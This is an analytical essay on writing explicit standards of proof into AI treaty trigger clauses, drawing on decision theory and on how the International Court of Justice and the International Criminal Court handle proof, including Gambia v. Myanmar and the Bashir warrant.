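# Writing an explicit standard of proof into AI treaty trigger clauses

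## Trigger clauses, standards of proof and the choice drafters face

A trigger clause is a treaty provision that imposes a duty once somebody finds that a stated condition exists. Under the mutual-defence article of the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, an armed attack on one member obliges the others to assist it. Draft treaties on artificial intelligence also use trigger clauses, but most contain little about proof. These clauses would let states keep training AI systems until a specified danger sign appeared, and would then require them to halt or slow down.

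A trigger clause can be based on training compute or on capability. A compute trigger imposes a duty once a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model, while a capability trigger depends on what an AI system can do. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues put 98 statements about such thresholds to 166 experts, who criticized both kinds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts widely agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not decide on its own whether a system is unacceptable. Its advantage is that outsiders can measure and check it. Capability thresholds are closer to what people fear, but the experts generally thought the available tests of models were too limited to make such thresholds easy to set or evaluate. Whether crossing a capability threshold should lead to a pause in development was among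 the questions that divided them most.

The difference matters for proof. A developer can hide a large training run, but once inspectors have the records, the compute question is arithmetic. Two honest experts can read the same test logs and disagree about what a model is capable of. The following clause is hypothetical, and serves as the running example from here on:

> Each party shall halt the training of stronger models once the expert panel finds that an existing model can take over a defended company network without human help.

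Suppose the model took over several simulated networks in tests, but no live defenders were working against it, and the panel doesn't know how much difference they would have made. After long discussion, its members put the probability that the model has the ability at 65%. They cannot tell from the clause whether that is enough to trigger it.

### Four choices inside one clause

The *standard of proof* is how sure the finder of fact must be before treating a fact as established. Kinsch (2009), in the essay collection *Diritti individuali e giustizia internazionale* (individual rights and international justice), adopts an English judge's wording for it, "the degree of persuasion which the tribunal must feel". Drafters often confuse it with three other things.

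The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. Jus Mundi's *Standard of proof*, an entry in a legal reference service, notes that knowing who has to prove something does not tell us how well they have to prove it. Suppose the treaty sets the standard at 75%, and the evidence shows a 65% probability that the model has the ability that would trigger a halt. If the party that wants a halt bears the burden, it falls short of the standard and training continues. If the state doing the training bears the burden, it must show a 75% probability that the model lacks the ability. The same evidence puts that probability at only 35%, so training stops.

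A *decision rule* is the vote or procedure by which a body acts, such as a three-quarters majority. Suppose all nine members of a panel think there is a 65% chance that the trigger condition has been met. All of them would vote for the halt if the standard were "more likely than not", and none would if it were 75%, whether the treaty requires a simple majority or unanimity. Opinions on a real panel would vary, so the voting rule would matter a good deal, but negotiators who have agreed on a three-quarters majority still have not told members how confident they must be to vote for a halt.

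The *standard of review* is how far a second body defers to the findings of the first. A court hearing an appeal from the panel might weigh the evidence again, or ask only whether a reasonable panel could have reached 65%. Even the most deferential court would have to know whether 65% meets the standard of proof. Kinsch mentions European Union competition cases, in which a high standard of proof before the European Commission is combined with strict review by the court, but a high standard could equally be combined with lenient review.

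### The usual standards and their percentages

Standards of proof could in principle form a continuum, but Clermont observes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that in practice there are three: the balance of probabilities (Americans say "preponderance of the evidence"), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Authorities use a weaker test, reasonable grounds, for preliminary steps such as an arrest.

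The percentages in the table come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, expressed standards of proof as percentages. The figure for "reasonable grounds" is the one the judges gave for "probable cause", its nearest American counterpart.

| Standard of proof, weakest first | Rough meaning | Judges' average (standard deviation) | Halt at 65%? |
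|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | A sensible basis for the belief, which may yet prove wrong | 49.7% (16.6) | Yes |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | 54.4% (5.4) | Yes |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above more likely than not, short of the criminal standard | 73.4% (10.6) | No |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No remaining doubt for which one can give a reason | 90.1% (7.0) | No |

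These numbers are conventions, not law. American courts express the standards in words, and many judges prefer it that way. The US Supreme Court has held that probable cause is incapable of "quantification into percentages", and a dissenting appeal judge in Washington called the attempt to put a figure on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority in that case overturned a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten.

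The words alone leave the threshold unclear, though. Lawyers often read clear and convincing evidence as about 75%, which would make the panel's 65% too low. But a judge one standard deviation below the survey's average would put the threshold near 63% and order the halt. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, asked all US federal judges for numbers and concluded that the standards are ambiguous enough to confuse the people who apply them. According to *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review in *Psychological Science*, mock juries in experiments found for plaintiffs less often as the standard rose when researchers stated it as a probability, but not when they defined it only in words.

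Under a *rule-out standard*, unlike those in the table, the precaution applies unless somebody can show that the capability is absent. AI companies use such tests in their safety frameworks. If there is a 65% chance that the model can take over the network, nobody can show that it can't, so the halt applies. It would very probably apply at 20% too.

### Working back from the cost of error

One way to choose a threshold is to ask what each mistake would cost. In a *false halt* the parties stop training although the model lacked the ability; call the cost of that H. With a *missed trigger* they carry on although the model had it; call that cost M. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, a halt has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and carrying on has an expected cost of pM. The two are equal at

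p* = H / (H + M)

and above p* a halt is the cheaper bet.

If a missed trigger is nine times as harmful as a false halt, then M = 9H, and the threshold p* is H/10H, or 10%. The panel's 65% is far above that. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. A negotiator who insists on 75% is treating a false halt as three times as harmful as a missed trigger, which is hard to square with thinking the capability is dangerous enough to need a treaty.

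The reasoning comes from criminal law, where John Kaplan set it out in 1968. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) restates it as a rule that the worse a wrongful acquittal is compared with a wrongful conviction, the lower the best standard of proof. William Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty persons had better escape than one innocent suffer gives a threshold of 91%, if it is read to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) applies the same formula to preventive detention, which resembles a capability trigger more closely than criminal punishment does because its purpose is to avert harm. If failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, the threshold drops to 9%.

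Laurence Tribe objected in 1971 that Kaplan had left out the harms and benefits of correct decisions. Treating H and M as differences fixes this. H becomes how much worse a false halt is than rightly carrying on, and M becomes how much worse a missed trigger is than rightly halting. Suppose a false halt causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed trigger a loss of 9. A justified halt also causes a loss of 1, since the parties forgo the training either way, so M is 8 and p* rises from 10% to about 11%. The correction is small here but can be large in criminal trials, where Jellema reports that different reasonable values for correct verdicts put the threshold anywhere from 55% to 95%, even with Blackstone's ratio held fixed.

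Disagreement about how bad each kind of error is poses a more serious difficulty. Jellema describes a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals that asked former patients and doctors to compare using restraints needlessly with failing to use them when necessary. The median patient counted one needless restraint as equal to 141 failures, while the median doctor counted one failure as equal to seven needless restraints. In the formula, those answers become thresholds of about 99% and 12.5%. There is no reason to expect a state with a large AI industry and a state without one to agree more closely. But the formula can focus their argument on H and M, the values they actually disagree about, instead of on adjectives.

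A threshold as low as 10% also fits poorly with the word "finds". Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, considers it a problem for a theory of criminal proof if it could require a judge to convict someone who is probably innocent, and develops an account in which the threshold never falls below one half. The moral objection is weaker here because a halt is not a verdict of guilt, but at 10% the panel would still sometimes have to "find" that a model can do what its members think it probably can't. Drafters who believe that M is much larger than H would do better to write a rule-out standard, under which the halt applies unless the panel is more than 90% sure that the model lacks the ability. This keeps the same threshold without requiring the panel to declare something true that it thinks is probably false.

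The formula also treats the evidence as fixed. Koppl objected that a proposal to lower the standard of proof for repeat offenders would give the police a reason to pin unsolved crimes on them. Governments and developers would presumably also respond to a treaty threshold by changing what they allege and what they choose to test. Setting p* = 10% also does not mean there will be nine false halts for every missed trigger. The actual mix of errors depends on how many models have the ability and how good the tests are.

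### Writing the standard down or leaving it out

Drafters can state in the treaty how sure the finding body must be, or leave that to the body itself. Treaties nearly always leave it to the body. Kinsch calls provisions on the standard of proof "rare and mostly imprecise". International criminal tribunals are the main exception, since their governing texts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The convention behind many arbitrations between investors and states has a more typical provision, which allows the annulment of an award if the tribunal "manifestly" exceeded its powers. Jus Mundi treats "manifestly" as a heightened standard of proof, but it is hard to say how much higher that standard is.

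When a treaty does not specify a standard of proof, adjudicators have mostly not said publicly which one they applied. Wolfrum (2007), in *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication*, writes that international courts have not felt obliged to explain which standard they used. Zavala Achurra and Salas Kantor, in *Towards a Predictable Standard of Proof in International Adjudication*, find that in practice the outcome often depends on whose evidence the tribunal finds more persuasive. Arbitrators usually default to the balance of probabilities but disagree over whether fraud and corruption require a higher standard. The International Court of Justice requires more certainty for graver charges.

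Some scholars approve of this freedom, arguing that if states trust a judge to weigh the evidence, they can trust the judge to decide how much of it is enough. A better argument is that H and M differ from case to case, so one threshold for all cases will be wrong in most of them. Criminal law accepts this drawback. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same standard governs war crimes at the International Criminal Court and petty theft in a local court. Jellema adopts the legal scholar Erik Lillquist's test for choosing between a flexible standard and a fixed one. Under this test, a flexible standard is preferable if the right threshold varies widely between cases and the people applying it are unlikely to stray far from what the lawmakers would have wanted, while a fixed one is preferable if the threshold varies little and they are likely to stray.

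The network clause concerns one capability and has one consequence, so the right threshold should vary little between cases, which favours writing it into the text. It would be harder to choose a single number for a clause covering everything from network attacks to persuasion.

Kinsch gives a reason to expect panel members to stray from a common standard of proof if the treaty doesn't set one, which is that national legal systems do not share a standard for non-criminal cases. English courts ask whether a fact is more probable than not, while French and German courts in principle require the judge's full conviction even in a civil dispute. Kinsch quotes a 1994 remark that judges at the European Court of Justice had plausibly once each applied the standard of the legal system they trained in. Without a written standard, jurists on a treaty panel could all agree that there was a 65% chance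 the trigger had been met and still split over the halt, with the member from London voting for it and the member from Munich voting against.

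## The International Court of Justice: an unwritten standard that rises with gravity

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, has worked since 1946 without a standard of proof in its Statute or Rules. The nearest provision applies when one side stays away. It requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the other side's claim is "well founded in fact and law", but does not specify how certain they must be. The judges use *gravity scaling*, which means they require more certainty for more serious allegations. The judges also decide how serious an allegation is and how much certainty it calls for.

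### Corfu Channel, Bosnia and Croatia

The practice goes back to the Court's first dispute between states, *Corfu Channel* (1949). In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state needed a degree of certainty that the evidence did not reach. Britain won on its other claim, that Albania had at least known about the mines. Because Albania had exclusive control of its coast, the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

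That is the language of the criminal standard, and the Court used it for the milder allegation, that Albania knew about the mines. If Britain had to prove that beyond reasonable doubt, it is hard to see how the charge of connivance could have required much more certainty.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. The Court said that charges of exceptional gravity required "fully conclusive" evidence and that the judges had to be "fully convinced". Bosnia also claimed that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide and to punish those who committed it. For these claims the Court required "proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", but it never explained how far below "fully conclusive" that level lies.

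The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but not that Serbia itself had done so. They held that Serbia had failed in its duties to prevent and punish genocide. The failure to prevent was easier to establish partly because Bosnia did not have to show that Serbia shared the killers' purpose. The Court reads the Genocide Convention as requiring a state to act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

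The hardest thing to prove in a genocide case is the intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, which the Convention requires. Governments seldom write that intent down, so applicants usually ask the judges to infer it from a pattern of conduct. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court held that it could do so only if genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from the acts. Croatia and Serbia had each accused the other of genocide, and both lost. A critic on the law blog Opinio Juris (2026) later described the "fully conclusive" standard and the inference test as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare".

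### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar over the army's "clearance operations" against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. By the hearings of January 2026, the two sides agreed on the wording of the standard of proof. The Gambia had the burden of proof, and its counsel Philippe Sands told the judges that the remaining question was whether they were "fully convinced", Courthouse News reported. Myanmar's lawyers argued that this was effectively proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though the defendant was a state and the case was not criminal. Questions from Judges Hilary Charlesworth and Mahmoud Hmoud helped make the standard of proof a recurring issue in the oral argument, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026).

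On 19 November 2026 the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state. The judgment, the ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), has 646 numbered paragraphs. Only paragraph 80 is about the standard of proof, while 49 are about the weight of particular kinds of evidence. In a two-part post, EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic reports that the Court affirmed in paragraph 80 that genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that the certainty needed depends on the seriousness of the allegation. He considers this standard indistinguishable in practice from the criminal one.

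But much of The Gambia's evidence came from investigators who had worked to a lower standard. The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar had based its findings on "reasonable grounds to believe", and judges put the nearest American counterpart of that standard at about 50%. Christopher Staker, Myanmar's lead counsel, argued that neither the Mission's reports nor the statements it had collected were good enough for the Court to consider (CNI News, 2026). The Court disagreed. It treated the findings with some caution because of the lower standard, but it considered the Mission's methods rigorous and the Mission, on the whole, even more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. It gave considerable weight to reports by another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected its evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind.

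A court can logically reach near-certainty using findings that investigators made at a 50% standard, provided that other evidence supports them. Suppose a report leaves the chance that soldiers planned a particular massacre at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Satellite images that are four times as likely if the report is right as if it is wrong raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A deserter then gives testimony of the same strength. If the testimony is independent of the images, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the deserter is only repeating what the report contained, the testimony adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. An AI treaty panel would face the same problem with reports from national testing institutes, since five reports based on the same simulated network may be little stronger evidence than one.

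The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about intent, but much less about what had happened. The Court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that the operations had partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment. The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations.

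Myanmar argued that its forces had been fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. The majority accepted that the attacks had happened, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". It considered, among other things, the selective targeting of Rohingya villages, the sexual violence, the attacks on children and the organized resettlement of other communities on Rohingya land. It said it was "fully convinced" that the forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya group.

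*The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg 2026) summarizes a clarification of the inference test that both camps accepted. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it can exist alongside other intents. An army may want to drive a people out and also to destroy it. Evidence of a plan to expel the Rohingya would therefore defeat the charge only if the plan reasonably explained the whole pattern without any intent to destroy.

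In a joint opinion, Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress concluded that it did. They considered forced displacement and collective punishment reasonable explanations, so in their view the test was not met even if every fact the UN bodies reported was true. They accused the majority of claiming to follow precedent while reading "destruction" a little more flexibly than before and being far more flexible about evidence.

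The high standard still had some effect. The Court rejected a claim of direct and public incitement by 14 votes to 1, and it found no conclusive proof of measures to prevent births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia had alleged. The judges also agreed more widely on questions that depended less on Myanmar's intent. They found by 11 votes to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it had failed to pass the laws the Convention requires.

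### The same words, applied differently

Milanovic thinks the formula stayed the same overall, but the Court's assessment of the evidence became "substantially more flexible". He identifies one clear departure from precedent, on the duty to prevent genocide, but none on the standard of proof. He thinks the dissenters' complaint has some validity as a description of what happened, but that the majority's approach was legitimate on the whole.

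Part of the explanation is who had examined the evidence first. In the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the Court could work from the judgments of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and it had an obvious incentive to stay consistent with them. For Myanmar, it relied mainly on UN investigators. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), written on the day of the judgment, Milanovic also points to the Court's changing membership and notes that the dissenters included judges who had sat in the earlier cases. He leaves open whether those cases would have ended differently under the 2026 approach.

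A government trying to predict the Court could have compared the wording of 2007 with that of 2026 and found no sign of a change. But the judgment also shows the limits of written standards. All fifteen judges applied the same demanding formula, yet nine were fully convinced and six were not. Even if the Genocide Convention had required "fully conclusive evidence" from the start, the judges would still have had to decide whether forced displacement was a reasonable alternative explanation. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing such explanations, in which they ask first whether the evidence supports each one and then whether it really excludes genocidal intent.

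Charlesworth, who was in the majority, was unhappy with the "fully conclusive" standard, but Milanovic reports that the Court reaffirmed it despite her invitation to change its approach. She treats the standard as confined to genocide, whereas he thinks it would apply equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity under the existing case law. So 77 years after *Corfu Channel*, a state that wants to bring a war-crimes claim still can't be sure whether it must prove the claim to near-certainty or to a lower standard.

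### The case for flexibility and its critics

One argument for flexibility is that a government that commits atrocities usually controls the place where they happened, so it can keep investigators out and destroy evidence. If judges required every applicant to match the quality of proof produced in a criminal trial, the governments that obstructed investigators most would be the least likely to be held responsible. *Corfu Channel* had already offered an answer by allowing inferences to be drawn more freely against a state with exclusive control of the territory.

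According to The Conversation, six Western states that intervened in the Myanmar case also pressed the Court to read genocide more expansively than it had before. In a joint declaration, they warned against setting the threshold for inferring intent so high that findings of genocide would become nearly impossible.

Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. Their objection is as much about the definition of the crime as its proof, but the two are hard to separate in practice. A court that accepts weaker evidence of an intent to destroy will sometimes find genocide where there was only an intent to expel.

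Critics have argued most strongly for an explicit standard in cases about self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States claimed self-defence for its attacks on Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, blaming Iran for a missil​e that had struck a tanker and a mine that had damaged an American frigate. The Court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the defence. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that the Court had not stated the standard it was applying. James Green, a scholar of the law on the use of force, argued in a 2009 article that the Court's standards for self-defence had fluctuated from case to case and that it should adopt a single explicit standard of clear and convincing evidence.

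Self-defence is a good candidate for this because the government has to act first. It may have only days to decide whether it can lawfully strike back, based on intelligence that no judge will see for years. If it can't tell whether "highly suggestive" evidence is enough, it has little legal guidance when it must decide. A government deciding whether an AI treaty obliges it to halt a training run would be in much the same position.

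Self-defence claims also involve two kinds of gravity. Accusing a state of launching an armed attack is very serious, so the Court's approach calls for strong proof. But a state that really is under attack may suffer badly if it waits for strong proof, and the Court's formula does not account for that danger.

### Grave accusation or grave danger

Suppose negotiators adopt the network clause without a standard of proof, and the expert panel follows the Court's practice. The panel still estimates a 65% probability that the model can take over a defended company network.

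One member considers a positive finding a grave step against the developer's home state, because it would halt a major industry and other governments would conclude that the state had allowed someone to build a dangerous weapon. This member wants something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges put at about 90%, and votes against the halt. Another member considers the harm criminals could do with the model. By the break-even reasoning, a more harmful missed trigger calls for a lower threshold, so this member would accept 10% and votes for the halt. Both are sincerely matching the certainty they require to the gravity of the matter.

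The Court's precedents favour the member who wants 90%, because they come from disputes about whether a state had broken the law. But the network clause can apply when nobody has broken the law, since a state can comply fully with the treaty and still be home to the model that triggers the halt. If the panel treated the finding as an accusation anyway, it would protect people least where the danger was greatest. For example, if the clause also covered models that could knock a company's website offline, the panel might order a halt over the website at 65% and refuse one over the network at the same probability, because the network finding was more serious.

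The only-reasonable-inference test would also weigh against a halt. The panel must infer what the model could do against live defenders from a pattern of successful attacks on simulated networks. The simulations may have been too easy, and while that remains a reasonable explanation of the results, the panel could not order a halt, however worrying the rest of the evidence. Klamberg's distinction would help the case for a halt a little. Easy simulations do not show that the model would fail on a hard one, just as a plan to expel a people does not show that nobody intended to destroy it. But the panel would still have to rule out that the model succeeded only because the tests were easy, which it can't do at 65%.

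English judges faced the same conflict in child protection. Earlier decisions had suggested that the graver the alleged abuse, the stronger the evidence a court needed to intervene, which could leave the children at greatest risk with the least protection. In *Re B* (2008) the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected the idea that the standard should move with gravity and kept the balance of probabilities for every case. Baroness Hale pointed out that the consequences of a mistake were "serious either way", since a child might lose her family or might remain in danger. Under that standard, the AI panel would order the halt at 65% but would refuse one at 45% even if the danger were enormous.

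The International Court of Justice does respond to danger when it orders urgent measures. At that stage an applicant has to show only that the rights it claims are plausible and that they face a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. In 2019 Myanmar's counsel William Schabas argued that The Gambia could not meet even this test. In his speech, printed as *Professor William Schabas's Full Transcript in Myanmar's defense in genocide trial*, he relied on the Court's own precedents and stressed that the judges had decided *Croatia v. Serbia* by 15 votes to 2. In January 2020 the Court nonetheless unanimously ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) recounts. The judges agreed that the danger justified an order on far less evidence than near-certain proof of genocide,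 over which a partly different bench would later split nine to six.

An AI panel could likewise separate protecting people from assigning blame. It could treat a model's capability as a question about danger, while the Court's demand for more certainty makes sense for accusations that a state hid the model, falsified its test results or kept training after a halt. Even then, following *Corfu Channel*, the panel could draw inferences more freely against a state that alone controls the laboratory and the test logs, because that state should not benefit from the gaps in the evidence.

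The duty to prevent genocide shows that a treaty can require action against a danger without setting a low standard of proof. The Court holds that the duty begins when there is a serious risk of genocide, although a state is liable for breaching it only if genocide follows. The network clause could similarly require a halt once the panel finds "a serious risk that an existing model can take over a defended company network". A panel that sees a 65% chance that a model has this capability might be almost certain that the risk is serious, so it could order the halt even under a "fully conclusive" standard. The negotiators would still have to decide how large a probability counts as a serious risk.

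## The International Criminal Court and claims commissions: graded standards in the text

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, sets out how sure the court's officials must be, unlike the treaty governing the International Court of Justice. The Rome Statute contains *graded standards*, meaning several written standards of proof that become stricter as the consequences become more serious.

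### From investigation to conviction

| Decision | What the evidence must provide | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation (Article 53) | A reasonable basis to believe that somebody has committed a crime the Court can try | The Prosecutor | Investigators collect evidence |
| Issue an arrest warrant (Article 58) | Reasonable grounds to believe that this person committed such a crime | Pre-trial judges | Arrest and detention |
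| Confirm the charges (Article 61) | Substantial grounds to believe that the person committed the crime charged | Pre-trial judges | A full trial |
| Convict (Article 66) | Proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Trial judges | Prison, for life in the gravest cases |

The Statute doesn't define these phrases. Substantial grounds must lie between reasonable grounds (roughly 50%, going by the survey of American judges) and proof beyond reasonable doubt (roughly 90%). If pre-trial judges thought there was a 65% chance that a suspect was guilty, they could issue a warrant, while trial judges with the same estimate would have to acquit. It is unclear whether 65% would be enough to confirm the charges.

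The break-even formula explains much of the rise. With Blackstone's ratio, it puts the threshold for conviction at 91%. The two errors are closer in seriousness when judges consider an arrest. An innocent suspect may lose months or years of freedom, but a guilty one who stays free may flee, obstruct the investigation or go on committing the crime. Article 58 lists these dangers as the grounds that can make an arrest necessary. The Court also can't hold a trial without the accused, so a mistaken refusal to arrest may end the case, while judges can still discover a mistaken arrest at the confirmation hearing or the trial. A threshold near 50% is therefore plausible for a warrant.

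The evidence should also improve as a case proceeds. At the confirmation hearing, the Prosecutor can rely on documents and summaries instead of calling witnesses. Under Article 61 of the International Criminal Court's Statute, judges who find the evidence insufficient can reject a charge or adjourn the hearing and ask for more. The arrest warrant no longer covers a rejected charge, but the Prosecutor can present the charge again with additional evidence. An early mistake in either direction is therefore easier to correct than a wrongful conviction.

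The Statute sets an even lower threshold for protecting suspects. A person whom investigators are about to question has the right to a lawyer and the right to remain silent if there are "grounds to believe" that the person has committed a crime. The drafters had little reason to demand strong evidence before granting these rights.

None of these standards depends on the charge. The Prosecutor must show reasonable grounds to get a warrant, whether the crime is genocide or the destruction of a single historic building. But in the Court's first genocide case, the pre-trial judges required stronger proof.

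### The warrant for Omar al-Bashir

In July 2008 the Prosecutor requested a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over his government's campaign against rebels and civilians in Darfur. In March 2009 the pre-trial judges approved it for war crimes and crimes against humanity but voted two to one against including genocide.

The Prosecutor had relied entirely on inference to show an intent to destroy the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. The majority thought the crimes could reasonably have other explanations. For example, even if the government had tried to conceal what its forces did, it might have been hiding war crimes rather than genocide. The majority read the government's public statements as signs of an intent to persecute, not to destroy.

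The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010) quotes two consecutive paragraphs of the majority's decision, in which they moved from the right standard to a much stricter one. In the first, they required that the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence be that there were *reasonable grounds to believe* in genocidal intent. Taken literally, this adds little, because judges need only be sure that the grounds are reasonable. In the second, they said they must refuse the warrant if genocidal intent itself was "only one of several reasonable conclusions". Suppose the evidence made genocide 60% likely and a brutal counter-insurgency without genocidal intent 40% likely. There would be reasonable grounds to believe in genocide, but the majority's test would still rule out a warrant because the other explanation was also reasonable.

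Judge Anita Ušacka dissented. She wrote that an inference of genocidal intent had to be reasonable but did not have to be the only reasonable one, and that the majority was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Two Sudanese organizations, a trade union federation and the Sudan International Defence Group, defended the refusal on appeal. They pointed out that Article 58 requires judges to be "satisfied" that reasonable grounds exist, and they took "satisfied" to mean certain. They also argued that Ušacka and the majority had agreed on the standard and disagreed only about the evidence.

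In February 2010 the five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision on genocide. They reasoned that a Prosecutor who shows that genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion has eliminated every reasonable doubt, which is the standard for conviction. The Statute words the standard differently for a warrant, for confirming charges and for a conviction, and the judges found it "evident from the wording" that a warrant required the least. They also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which allows an arrest on facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person *may* have committed the offence.

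The appeal judges sent the question of whether the evidence met the correct standard back to the pre-trial judges, so their ruling added no genocide charges to the warrant. The American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2010) observed that people eager for progress in the case might see little importance in the ruling. Five months after it, however, the pre-trial judges found reasonable grounds for three counts of genocide on the Prosecutor's original application. In the International Criminal Court's *Second Warrant of Arrest for Omar Hassan Ahmad Al Bashir* (2010), they applied "the standard of proof as identified by the Appeals Chamber" to the question of genocidal intent.

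The change of standard may not be the whole explanation, because only one of the three judges from 2009 was still on the bench. The correction also had little practical effect on Bashir, since Sudan had still not handed him over ten years later.

### Correcting a standard that nobody wrote down

An appeal court can correct an unwritten standard, as the House of Lords did in the child-protection case *Re B*, but English judges had centuries of case law and a settled default standard to work from. Judges on a new treaty body would have neither, so they would have to decide what the standard was before finding that the lower panel had departed from it. A government that disliked the result could plausibly accuse them of inventing the rule.

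The written standards also allowed the appeal judges to treat the strict test as an error of law and reverse it without weighing the evidence again. If Article 58 had merely told judges to issue warrants in suitable cases, the Sudanese organizations' second argument would have been much harder to answer. The majority would have found the evidence of genocide too weak and Ušacka would have found it strong enough, but nobody could have shown that either had broken a rule.

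The Statute's several standards made each one easier to interpret. "Reasonable grounds" is vague, but it must require less than "substantial grounds", and both must require less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a treaty had only one standard, an appeal body would have nothing in the text to compare it with.

The pre-trial judges also made the error easy to find by explaining their test at length. If they had written only that the evidence did not satisfy them, the appeal judges might have suspected that the standard was too high but could not have proved it. A drafter who wants a standard that reviewers can enforce therefore needs both a rule requiring the finding body to give reasons and a second body with the power to review them. The International Court of Justice, for example, gives long reasons, but no higher court can review them.

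### Gbagbo and Blé Goudé: stopping a trial halfway

The Statute doesn't set a standard for every decision. Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and his ally Charles Blé Goudé went on trial in 2016 for crimes against humanity during the violence that followed the country's 2010 election. After the prosecution presented its evidence, the defence asked the judges to end the trial without hearing a defence case.

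In English-speaking legal systems, this is a request to find that there is "no case to answer". The Rome Statute does not mention the procedure or set a standard for it. In the earlier trial of Kenya's deputy president, William Ruto, and the broadcaster Joshua Sang, the judges had asked whether a reasonable court *could* convict on the prosecution's evidence, which they assumed for this purpose to be broadly credible. A prosecutor can meet that test more easily than proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a court that could convict might still decide not to.

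In January 2019 the trial judges acquitted both men by two votes to one, but the two majority judges disagreed on the test. Judge Cuno Tarfusser saw no place in the Statute for a halfway procedure and considered proof beyond reasonable doubt the only relevant standard. Judge Geoffrey Henderson accepted the procedure and asked whether a reasonable court could convict, although he examined the quality of the evidence closely. Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia, in dissent, thought a reasonable court could convict and would have continued the trial.

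The Prosecutor appealed, partly on the ground that the majority had acquitted without a clearly defined standard. The appeal judges upheld the acquittals in March 2021, by three votes to two. The Statute had no article against which they could check the trial judges' test, and they split over an issue on which the appeal judges in the Bashir case had been unanimous. This gap in the Statute probably did not change the verdict, since both trial judges in the majority considered the prosecution's evidence very weak. But it left the two defendants waiting more than two years to learn whether their acquittals would stand.

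Judges in the case had also disagreed about a standard that the Statute does contain. In 2013 a majority of the pre-trial judges adjourned Gbagbo's confirmation hearing because they found the evidence insufficient. One judge dissented, arguing that the others were asking for more than "substantial grounds" required. A year later, after the Prosecutor added evidence, a majority confirmed the charges.

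Gbagbo spent more than seven years in detention before his acquittal, although no court had found more than substantial grounds to believe that he was guilty. A low standard for a provisional measure is easier to defend if the measure is short. The Statute tries to limit long detention by requiring judges to review it periodically and release the suspect if the conditions for arrest no longer hold. For the same reason, an AI treaty that lets a panel impose a temporary halt based on modest evidence would need a rule for when the halt can continue.

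### Mass claims after the invasion of Kuwait

Claims commissions have graded their requirements for a different reason. These bodies decide who should receive compensation, often after a war. States have created more than 400 of them since 1794, according to *Launching an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2023), and designed each one for its own dispute.

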